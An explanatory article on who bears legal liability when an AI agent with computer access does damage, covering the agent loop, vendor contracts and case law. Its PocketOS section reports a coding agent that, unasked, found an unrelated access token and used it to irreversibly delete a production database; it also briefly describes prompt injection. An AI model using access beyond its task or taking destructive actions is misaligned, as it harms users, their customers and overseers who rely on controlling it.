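# Who is liable when an AI agent with access to your computer does damage: the user, the product vendor or the model provider

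## How a thin agent product works and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can explain why a program fails, but an agent can also edit the program's files, run the tests and try again. To do that on someone's own computer, it needs local execution powers, which let it run commands, change files and use the passwords and access keys on the machine. The same powers also let it delete the wrong folder, send a secret to a stranger or damage someone else's system.

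More than one company usually supplies such an agent. The model provider trains a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and serves it over an API, an interface through which other programs send the model text and get text back. The vendor supplies the agent product under its own name. In a thin product, which programmers call a wrapper, the vendor's code mainly supplies instructions, tools and an interface, while another company's model does the reasoning. The user is the person or business that installs the product and sets it to work. When the agent does damage, whoever owned the data or relied on the system bears the loss first, and the legal dispute is over whether someone else must compensate them.

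### The agent loop

A language model turns text into text. It cannot delete a file by itself; the software around it has to treat part of the model's output as a request and act on it. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the cycle runs roughly like this:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, along with a system prompt (the product's standing instructions), a description of each tool on offer and the conversation so far.
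2. The model replies with ordinary text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request, for example to run a particular command.
3. The software checks the call against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs the command on the user's machine.
4. The software sends the output back to the model, which responds to the new state of affairs. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

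Anthropic's worked example starts with the user's only input, a one-line request to fix the failing tests in one file. The model generates a call to run the tests, and the software runs them and returns three failures. The model then generates calls to read the two relevant files and, on the next turn, to make an edit and rerun the tests. The tests now pass, and the model reports success in one sentence. A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls, and the loop has no limit on turns or spending unless the developer sets one.

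The model works only from the text it receives, so it may be unable to tell a test database from a live one if nothing in that text distinguishes them. Web pages and emails that the agent opens also reach the model as text, just as the user's instructions do. An attacker can therefore plant a sentence in a page or message that the model mistakes for an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

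A safeguard's effect also depends on where it sits in the loop. A line in the system prompt that forbids deletion is more text for the model to take into account, and the model may still produce the forbidden command. A check at step 3 acts on the command itself. Developers using Anthropic's kit can approve some tools in advance, block others, or require a human to confirm an action before it happens. Blocking a call may not end the attempt, because the model gets a rejection message and, as Anthropic notes, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

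Control over the loop divides roughly as follows.

| Party | What it controls | What lies outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's training, its tendency to refuse, access to the API | The tools on offer, the permission checks, the keys on the user's machine |
| Vendor | The system prompt, the tools, the default permissions, any sandbox | The model's training, what the user stores and connects |
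| User | The task, the credentials within reach, the settings, the backups | The model's training and, in a closed product, the vendor's code |

A sandbox is an environment that limits what an agent's commands can reach. The table leaves out one participant, the outside service that a command acts on, such as a cloud host or an email provider. That service determines what an access key unlocks and whether anyone can undo a deletion.

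### Commercial wrappers, open-source wrappers and providers' own agents

Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere, is a commercial wrapper when it runs another company's model, such as one of Anthropic's. It can also run Anysphere's own smaller model, Composer. A customer can therefore change whether one company or two are behind the product by changing a setting.

OpenClaw is an open-source wrapper. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published its first version in November 2025 as Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. In February he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The MIT licence lets anyone use the code for free, alter it or build a service on it, and Chinese companies including Tencent have announced such services.

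OpenClaw runs on the user's own devices. An always-on process called the Gateway connects it to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, so the user can give it orders by text message. The Gateway handles routing, authentication and sessions, while a separate layer deals with the model, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*. The user chooses the model, which may be Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or China's DeepSeek. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the usual steps of intake, context assembly, model inference and tool execution. The system prompt combines a base text, extra context files and "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks. Outsiders can write skills, and Cisco's security researchers found that one third-party skill they tested sent data out without the user's knowledge. The model's instructions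 may therefore come from several authors, including some the user has never heard of.

OpenClaw's default settings leave much of the caution to the user. According to the May 2026 version of its security guide, commands run on the host machine without approval prompts unless the user tightens the setting. The developers called this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because they assumed that each installation serves one trusted operator. They also wrote that they usually close prompt injection reports without action unless the reporter shows a real bypass of an access control or sandbox. The sandbox is optional. Tools run on the host if it is off, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, and version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, still did not switch it on automatically.

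A newer overview, OpenClaw's *Security*, begins by claiming that the software "ships with conservative defaults". These mostly concern who can reach the agent. For instance, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. These settings keep strangers from giving the agent orders but do little about a bad command that follows from the owner's own request. Restricting the agent's tools also takes some knowledge. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that denying the file-writing tools but leaving the command tool available does not make the agent read-only, because shell commands can write files too.

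With Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the model provider also ships the agent. One company trains the model, writes the system prompt and sets the default permissions, so an injured user has no separate vendor to pursue. Anthropic's default for developers is the opposite of OpenClaw's in May 2026. If no rule allows a call, the software sends it to the developer's approval function, or refuses it if the developer has not supplied one. Users can undo such protection with a start-up flag, listed in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Claude Code also has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses a command can reach, though Anthropic cautions that it does not cover everything in a session and does not support native Windows.

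Accidents can still happen when the same company owns both the model and the agent. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

The categories also overlap. Anthropic sells developers the loop as well as the model, in a kit that bundles the Claude Code program for use inside other companies' products. A vendor that builds on the kit may have written very little of the code that runs commands on its customers' machines, even though it puts its name on the product and sets the permissions.

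### The PocketOS incident

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers depended on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and most later reports are based on it.

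By that account, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and he says he did not know it could also be used to delete data. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it used the token to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production data, and the backups that Railway kept with it were lost too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

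The next morning, a Saturday, people came to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

His wording implies that the deletion happened on Friday 24 April, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the same date. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

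Crane says Cursor advertised protection it did not deliver. He cites the company's published claims that its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop harmful commands, and its advice that humans should approve privileged operations. He also lists earlier failures. In one, from December 2025, he says a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is meant to keep the agent read-only until the user approves its plan.

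He judges Railway more harshly. Its API irreversibly deleted the data with no confirmation step, Railway stored backups in the same volume as the original data, and by his account every token gave full control ("effectively root"). More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether the data could be recovered. He adds that the company had promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion.

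He made no detailed accusation against Anthropic. He stressed that he had paid for the flagship model and configured it with explicit safety rules, and he left the question of "model-level responsibility versus integration-level responsibility" for a later piece.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway on the company's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the request carried a valid token and that the API accepted it as it would have accepted a request from any automated script. He disputed part of Crane's description, pointing out that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace or one project and that the token in this case had the widest scope available. But he conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. He also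 conceded that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it, while a program that did so through the API could not reverse it at all. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

The data was recovered. Crane posted on 27 April that Railway's chief executive had told him so, and Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data. He explained that Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. The permanent loss was therefore far smaller than Crane had feared, but the deletion still disrupted the weekend and led to hours of manual work. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when its article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported the recovery.

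This account comes largely from one side. Crane wrote it in the middle of a crisis, with lawyers already engaged, and it is not entirely consistent. He quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive but later complains that the chief executive had not personally responded in public. Railway did confirm the most important points in its post: an agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume through the API. Cursor has not similarly confirmed what its guardrails did or failed to do.

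The agent's "confession" deserves less weight than the headlines gave it. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had acted, and it listed the rules it had broken and admitted that it had guessed. A model generates such an answer as it does any other output, by continuing the text it has been given, which now included the deletion and Crane's demand for an explanation. The answer may be accurate, but it is not a record of what caused the earlier command. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, also advised readers to be skeptical of the details that came from the chatbot. The confession is more useful for the rules it quotes, which Crane compared with Cursor's published system prompt and his own project settings and found consistent. One of those rules forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is a tool for tracking versions of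 code, and the agent's request went to a cloud host's API, so on a literal reading the rule did not cover what happened.

The AI Incident Database lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as alleged developers, PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car-rental businesses as the parties harmed. PocketOS is therefore listed as both a deployer and a harmed party. The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that they had one with Cursor or Anthropic over this agent, which makes them third parties to those two companies.

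### Securing, compensating and agreeing to bear the loss

Arguments about cases like this one often run together three matters that the law keeps apart.

Regulation determines who must secure the product. A public authority enforces it, often before anyone has been harmed, and can order a company to fix a product or pay a fine. Fines go to the state, so if a regulator had fined Cursor over its safeguards, PocketOS would have received none of the money. A regulator's finding against a company can still help a victim who later sues.

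Liability determines who must compensate the person harmed, and that can be a company the person has never dealt with. For example, a rental firm that lost a day's business could try to claim against such a company if the law recognises its kind of loss.

Contracts set out who has agreed to bear the loss. A vendor's terms may cap what a customer can recover, or require the customer to reimburse the vendor if someone else sues. Such terms bind the parties that accepted them, within legal limits. A cap in Cursor's terms might block most of a claim by PocketOS but not affect a claim by a rental firm that had not accepted those terms.

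A vendor may meet every regulatory duty and still owe damages. If a court orders a model provider to pay a victim, the provider may have a contract that requires the vendor to reimburse it.

The main division in liability is between negligence, which requires fault, and strict liability, which does not. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove the harm and its cause, but not carelessness. In much of product liability law, a defect takes the place of fault, so the court examines the product more than its maker's conduct. A defect is a failing in a product's design, manufacture or warnings that makes its maker liable.

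On the PocketOS facts, a negligence claim against Cursor would depend on how a careful vendor would have handled commands that destroy data, and a design-defect claim on whether an agent that can find a stray token and use it to send a deletion request is safe enough. Against either claim, Cursor's lawyers would argue that PocketOS contributed to the loss by leaving the token in a file the agent could read and having no recent backup of its own.

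## The user pays: what contracts and usage policies say

Cursor's lawyers would probably cite the contract before mentioning the stray token or the missing backup. The standard terms of the large model providers and agent vendors leave most of the risk with the customer. They include caps on damages, indemnities (promises to reimburse another party if an outsider sues it) and disclaimers, which usually say that the product is supplied "as is", with no promise that it works.

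### From the model provider to the vendor

OpenAI's services agreement normally covers vendors that build agents on its models. The May 2025 version makes the customer, in this case the vendor, solely responsible for all use of the model's output. The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its own application. A later version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms.

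The 2025 version's only promise about quality is that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. Each side's liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. OpenAI indemnifies the vendor against claims that OpenAI's services infringe intellectual property, and the vendor indemnifies OpenAI against any outsider's claim related to the vendor's application. So if the vendor's application deletes a stranger's files and the stranger sues OpenAI, the vendor must pay OpenAI's lawyers and any damages, even if the vendor broke none of OpenAI's rules.

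Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a human should review it first. "Outputs" covers every response the model generates, so a command the model proposes appears to count as one. The terms carry no date on Anthropic's site, but ConductAtlas lists the effective date as 17 June 2025.

The vendor must also keep its users within Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a list of forbidden and restricted uses, and tell them that factual statements in outputs may be false and need checking. This warning covers only factual statements, so a vendor can give it without telling users that the agent might run a command that deletes their files. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* add notices for some products and override the main terms where the two conflict.

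Anthropic also caps each side's liability at twelve months' fees. Its terms rule out compensation for lost data and lost profits, and the cap applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability. The terms make no express exception for gross negligence, although the cap applies only as far as the law permits.

The indemnity that Anthropic asks of vendors is harder to interpret than OpenAI's. It covers third-party claims related to uses that break the usage policy or to the "Inputs" of the vendor or its users. Because an agent does nothing without an input, Anthropic's lawyers could argue that the clause covers most accidents. The vendor's lawyers would answer that it refers to infringing or private material that a customer uploads. The indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

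### From the vendor to the user

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, after the PocketOS incident, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the new name on 30 November. The contracts still name Anysphere as the vendor.

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a user who turns on a feature that runs the model's code without asking first assumes "all risks", including data loss. Users also bear the risk of relying on any of the model's suggestions. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor added this rule in June 2025. Anysphere caps its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the six months before the event, whichever is greater. ConductAtlas found the text of the terms unchanged between early September and 21 October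 2026.

Companies can sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* instead of the ordinary terms. It repeats the clause on automatic execution but adds a warranty that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. In a case like PocketOS's, a customer with this agreement could claim for breach of warranty if the documentation described guardrails that stop destructive commands and those guardrails failed.

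The agreement also disclaims warranties on behalf of Anysphere's "Key Technology Providers", which include the companies that supply its AI models. Users therefore agree that the model provider gives no warranties, even if they have no contract with it.

Other vendors have similar terms. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service*, which cover the coding agent Devin, make the customer responsible for all uses of the service, and its *Enterprise Terms of Service* extend this to uses that result indirectly from the customer's access. Cortex, a small vendor whose customers bring their own model API keys, states that the model provider generates all the agent's outputs and that Cortex makes no promise about their safety. Its customers have separate contracts with Cortex and the provider, and may find that neither company accepts responsibility for what the agent does.

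### Providers' own agents

When the model provider also supplies the agent, the user's rights can depend on how they access it. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to people who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan, and its commercial terms to those who use it through the API or a business plan.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software. The user is responsible for "all Actions" and agrees not to rely on any without independently confirming its accuracy. That requirement makes sense for a chatbot's answer but not for a deletion, because the files would be gone before the user could confirm anything. The user must also indemnify Anthropic for losses related to any use of the service or its Actions. This indemnity is much broader than the one Anthropic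 asks of its business customers.

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes users responsible for what "dots", the company's autonomous agents, do and share on their behalf. Users must give clear instructions, set suitable limits and review the agent's actions, with more oversight where the possible consequences are worse. ConductAtlas recorded these duties as new on 30 September 2026. This agent-specific clause applies in addition to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective since 1 January, which require an indemnity only from businesses and other organisations.

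### OpenClaw's licence and the refund request

OpenClaw's users get even less, because their only agreement with the authors is the MIT licence. It provides the code "as is", without a warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability for claims or damages.

One user still asked Peter Steinberger for a refund of tokens, the units in which model providers charge for use. According to Claw Times, which drew on Business Insider, the user had spent more than eight hours setting OpenClaw up to work on confidential board documents, then more hours correcting errors that included wrong financial figures and invented data. Steinberger posted the request on X and offered to return what the user had paid for OpenClaw, which was nothing.

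A commenter objected that many jurisdictions provide remedies for such damage, and Steinberger pointed to the licence. Another suggested that the user's own agent had written the request, and he replied "Very likely". The exchange is therefore weak evidence of what a court would do. It does show where the money goes with an open-source wrapper, since any payment for tokens would have gone to a model provider and not to Steinberger.

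Hobbyists who connect OpenClaw to Claude may also accept a contract written for businesses without realising it. From 18 February 2026, Anthropic restricted the use of consumer subscriptions with outside agents and urged people to switch to API keys, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*. API keys come under Anthropic's commercial terms, which the company describes as "not for consumer use".

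### The main terms compared

| Contract | Who answers for the agent | Most the customer can recover | What the customer must indemnify | Duties of oversight or notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, services agreement (May 2025 version) | The business customer, including for its own users | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Claims related to its application, its content or forbidden use | Keep users within OpenAI's policies |
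| Anthropic, commercial terms (17 June 2025) | The business customer | 12 months' fees, with nothing for lost data or profits | Claims related to inputs or forbidden use | Decide when a human should review outputs; warn users about false statements |
| OpenAI, terms of use (1 January 2026), with the service terms (13 November 2026) | The user | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Nothing for individuals; for organisations, claims arising from their use | Set limits and review the agent's actions |
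| Anthropic, consumer terms (8 October 2025) | The user | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Losses related to any use of the service | Confirm actions independently |
| Anysphere, terms of service (text of September and October 2026) | The user, who takes all risks of automatic execution | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Losses from misuse, breach of the terms or the law, or inputs that violate others' rights | Provide safeguards, testing and monitoring for automatic execution |
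| OpenClaw, MIT licence | The authors accept no liability | Nothing | Nothing | Keep the licence notice with copies of the code |

All six supply the product "as is", except that OpenAI makes business customers a promise about documentation. The indemnities that OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere give their business customers cover only intellectual property claims. These companies may pay for a customer's defence if the agent reproduces someone else's code, but the indemnity doesn't help the customer if the agent wipes someone else's server.

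### One loss, followed down the chain

Suppose these standard terms had governed the PocketOS deletion, and PocketOS was paying Cursor $200 a month. One rental firm loses $10,000, and PocketOS compensates it in full.

PocketOS now tries to recover the $10,000 from Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. It can recover at most six months of payments, or $1,200, so it bears at least $8,800. It may well bear the full amount, because Anysphere also excludes indirect losses and could argue that these include money PocketOS paid to its own customer. If PocketOS had turned on automatic execution, Anysphere would also argue that PocketOS had assumed the risk.

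If Cursor pays the $1,200, it could try to recover that from Anthropic. Cursor buys so much model access that a cap of twelve months' fees would hardly limit its claim, but the "as is" clause and the exclusion of indirect loss might defeat it. A customer of that size may also have negotiated its own contract. Either way, PocketOS bears most of the loss.

If the rental firm instead sues Anthropic directly and wins, Anthropic could demand the full $10,000 from Cursor, provided the indemnity covers the claim, because the cap does not apply to indemnities. Cursor could then demand that amount from PocketOS if PocketOS had misused the product or broken the terms, since the user's indemnity has no cap either. These contracts could therefore leave the user owing the full $10,000, although they limit claims in the other direction to $1,200.

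### The case for leaving the loss with the user

The user is usually the only party that knows what is on the machine. For example, the user can tell which folder holds a company's only copy of its accounts, and can back it up or keep the agent away from it.

Users also differ greatly in how much they could lose. A student and a company with a live customer database may pay the same subscription. If the vendor had to cover both users' losses, it would need to raise the price, and the student would help pay for the company's risk. Anysphere and Anthropic both state in their terms for individuals that they would not offer the service on those terms without the liability cap. The argument is stronger for free software, since a programmer who had to compensate every user of a free tool would have good reason not to publish it.

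Businesses can ask for more protection. US government buyers, for example, have their own versions of the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, the law firm Vorys advises lawyers to revisit AI contracts and settle who bears the risk of an agent's "emergent actions". Loyal Agents noted in a comparison of model providers' consumer terms that a vendor can also promise its customers more than its own supplier promises the vendor.

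These arguments are strongest for a company with a lawyer and a careful system administrator. Even Crane, by his account, did not know what his token could do. A small firm that clicks to accept standard terms has little chance to negotiate and probably has not compared the caps. The cap also gives the vendor less reason to prevent the loss.

### Where the contracts lose their force

Neither Cursor's liability cap nor Anthropic's would limit a claim by the rental firms, which are third parties to both companies' terms. An indemnity doesn't reduce the firms' rights either. It only determines which company ultimately bears the cost, and it is worth no more than the company that gave it can pay. If a two-person vendor goes bankrupt, the model provider that relied on its indemnity still owes the victim whatever the court ordered it to pay.

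Consumers have some protection even against terms they accepted. Under the EU's 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the seller performs badly. A $100 cap on liability for losing ten years of family photographs would be an obvious term to challenge. The new Product Liability Directive goes further and bars contractual exclusions of the liability it creates. A disclaimer also cannot release a manufacturer from its duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

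The companies plan for such rules. OpenAI has separate terms for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Anthropic has published separate consumer terms for the EEA and Switzerland and for the UK. Their American terms state that some jurisdictions do not allow all of the disclaimers. But Anthropic's European terms define a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, so a freelance programmer who loses a client's work would usually not qualify.

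American consumers rely more on the doctrine of unconscionability. In California, a court can refuse to enforce a term if it was agreed to unfairly and is too one-sided. But consumers may have difficulty getting before a court, because OpenAI's terms of use send most disputes to individual arbitration and prohibit class actions. Small claims courts remain open, but few people would arbitrate or sue to recover $100.

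Gross negligence is another limit, and this one can help businesses too. California's courts describe it as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's Supreme Court held that a release signed by the mother of a girl who drowned at a city summer camp could not cover gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court took a similar view of a commercial contract with a fire-alarm company whose dispatcher had ignored alarm signals. It held that gross negligence makes a clause unenforceable whether the clause excludes damages completely or limits them to a nominal sum.

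A $100 cap looks nominal beside a destroyed database, but the claimant would still have to prove gross negligence to get past it. A bug in a guardrail would not normally be enough. The claim would be stronger if the vendor knew that a safeguard did not work and kept advertising it. Crane alleges that a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode four months earlier. That would help his case, but he would need to show that the bug was connected to the deletion. When both parties are businesses, a court is much more likely to enforce a cap if the claim is for ordinary carelessness.

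### What a usage policy can do for a victim

A usage policy lets the model provider act against a user but does not require it to compensate anyone. Anthropic forbids unauthorised access to other people's systems and makes users responsible for the compliance of agents they build or deploy. This includes what an agent does through a browser or a connected system. A user whose agent breaks into a hospital's network may therefore breach the policy even if they did not ask for the break-in. Anthropic may warn the user or slow, suspend or end their access. Under the commercial terms, it owes the customer nothing for losses that a suspension causes.

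Losing access to a provider's models can threaten a vendor's whole business. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would cut Cursor off from its models on 12 November, and later postponed the cutoff without giving a new date, as AlternativeTo reported. A provider can also cut off a vendor whose default settings are reckless, and can act much faster than a court.

The hospital gains little directly from the breach of Anthropic's usage policy. It can report the break-in, and Anthropic may close the account, but the hospital is not a party to the policy, which neither entitles outsiders to compensation nor obliges Anthropic to step in. The breach also triggers the business customer's duty to indemnify Anthropic, so the user's side could even lose money without any of it reaching the hospital. The hospital's lawyers could still use the policy as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen this kind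 of harm. But to recover its losses, the hospital would need a separate legal claim, such as negligence.

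## The user pays: whoever sets an agent to work answers for it

The hospital's lawyers would probably look first at the user, who set the agent to work. The argument for making the user pay has three premises:

1. Software has no legal personality. It cannot own money or be sued, so either a person or company answers for the damage or the victim gets nothing.
2. Someone chose to give the agent its authority, by installing it, connecting it to accounts and setting it a task.
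3. Whoever takes the benefit of delegating work should bear its risks. Otherwise the user would keep the hours saved while strangers paid for the accidents.

The first premise is correct under current law. Some scholars would make AI agents legal persons, but an agent would still have nothing to pay with unless someone funded it. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is in a position to bear responsibility. That would undermine the second premise, but it is less of a problem when the agent runs on someone's own computer, because somebody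 had to install it and supply the credentials.

The second and third premises also apply to the product vendor and the model provider. A Cursor customer chooses to delegate, but Anysphere chose the default permissions and Anthropic chose to sell access to a model that can call tools. Both companies also make money from the delegation. The argument supports letting the victim sue the user, but it doesn't show that the user should bear the loss alone.

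### The analogy with employees

Agency law deals with people who act for others. The person who delegates is the principal, and the person who acts is the agent. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. Someone who hires an independent contractor is usually liable only if they were careless themselves, for example by choosing an incompetent contractor.

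These rules don't apply directly to software, because a legal agent has to agree to act for the principal and a program cannot do that. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. Contract law already partly works this way. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract between their users even if no human reviewed what the programs did.

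Liability for damage is harder to assign, because many legal wrongs depend on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that such rules might shield people who use AI programs from liability, because the programs lack intentions in the human sense. They propose objective standards instead. A court could ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or treat the program as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions. They also take from agency law the idea that a principal should not owe less care after replacing a human with a program. For example, if a clerk would be negligent to delete a customer's records without checking, an employer who uses software for the same job should not escape liability when the software deletes them unchecked.

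Ayres and Balkin count the people who design and deploy AI, not only its users, among the responsible humans. Their main examples, defamation and copyright, largely concern the companies behind the models. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) also attribute an AI system's conduct to people without making the system a legal person. But they would keep the concept of intention and have courts weigh several factors to decide when AI-generated conduct counts as intentional under a particular rule.

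One objection to the comparison with employees is that users should not have to answer for acts they could neither foresee nor control. An employer can train staff, watch them work and dismiss the ones who cut corners, but a user cannot retrain Claude and often does not know which command it will generate next.

One reply is that employers don't foresee everything their employees do either. A delivery company is liable when its driver runs a red light, even though it never told the driver to. The other reply is that users exercise control by choosing the tool and its permissions. They decide whether the agent can reach the live database, whether it needs approval to run a command and which passwords it can read.

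This reply is convincing for a user who starts Claude Code with the flag that skips permission checks, or who gives OpenClaw an administrator's password. It is less convincing for one who kept the vendor's default settings or who, like Crane, misjudged what a token could do. An approval prompt gives control only to someone who reads and understands it. If control consists of choices made beforehand, it mainly supports liability for choosing badly, which is negligence. Making a careful user pay as well requires the third premise, about benefit, which is stronger against a business that runs agents for profit than against a hobbyist.

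An AI agent may be more like a temporary worker than a permanent employee. When a staffing firm lends a worker to a client and the worker injures someone, American courts must decide whether the firm or the client is liable. The *Restatement* favours holding liable whichever was better placed to prevent the injury. With a coding agent, the model provider trained the model, the vendor set the agent's general rules and the user assigned the job. Under that test, either the user or the vendor might be liable, depending on who was better placed to prevent the particular accident.

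The comparison with an employee fits even less well in cases of prompt injection. An employee's act generally falls outside the scope of the job if it is part of a separate course of conduct that serves none of the employer's purposes. An agent that follows an instruction planted by an attacker is no longer doing the user's work, but unlike a disloyal employee, it hasn't knowingly turned against the user. A court would probably do better to ask whether the user took reasonable precautions.

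### Air Canada, Workday and California's AB 316

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that a chatbot could be held liable. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

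The Air Canada case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not hold that a company is liable for everything its software does, or consider whether a chatbot supplier should share the cost.

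*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, could extend responsibility to a vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the discrimination case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. She relied on the allegation that the software took part in the decisions rather than merely applying the employers' criteria.

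The legal agent in this ruling is Workday, not its software, and a court can order a company to pay. The case therefore counts against the view that only the user should be liable. But federal discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and no equivalent statute covers deleted databases. Lin was also deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, and she did not find that Workday had discriminated.

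A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, directly addresses Air Canada's defence. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI caused it autonomously. The provision therefore covers model providers, vendors and users. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

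AB 316 leaves most of the dispute open:

- It creates no new ground for a claim. The victim still has to establish liability under existing law, such as the general rule, quoted in an analysis for the California Legislature, that people answer for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill".
- The defendant may raise any other affirmative defence and offer evidence about causation or foreseeability.
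- The defendant may also offer evidence that someone else was at fault. The law does not rank developers, modifiers and users or divide the loss between them.

If a rental firm sued PocketOS under Californian law, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. It could still argue that no careful company would have expected a coding agent to search an unrelated file for a token, and that Cursor's guardrails and Railway's API were to blame. The two defences are hard to separate, because the more autonomous an agent is, the easier it is to argue that its user could not foresee what it would do.

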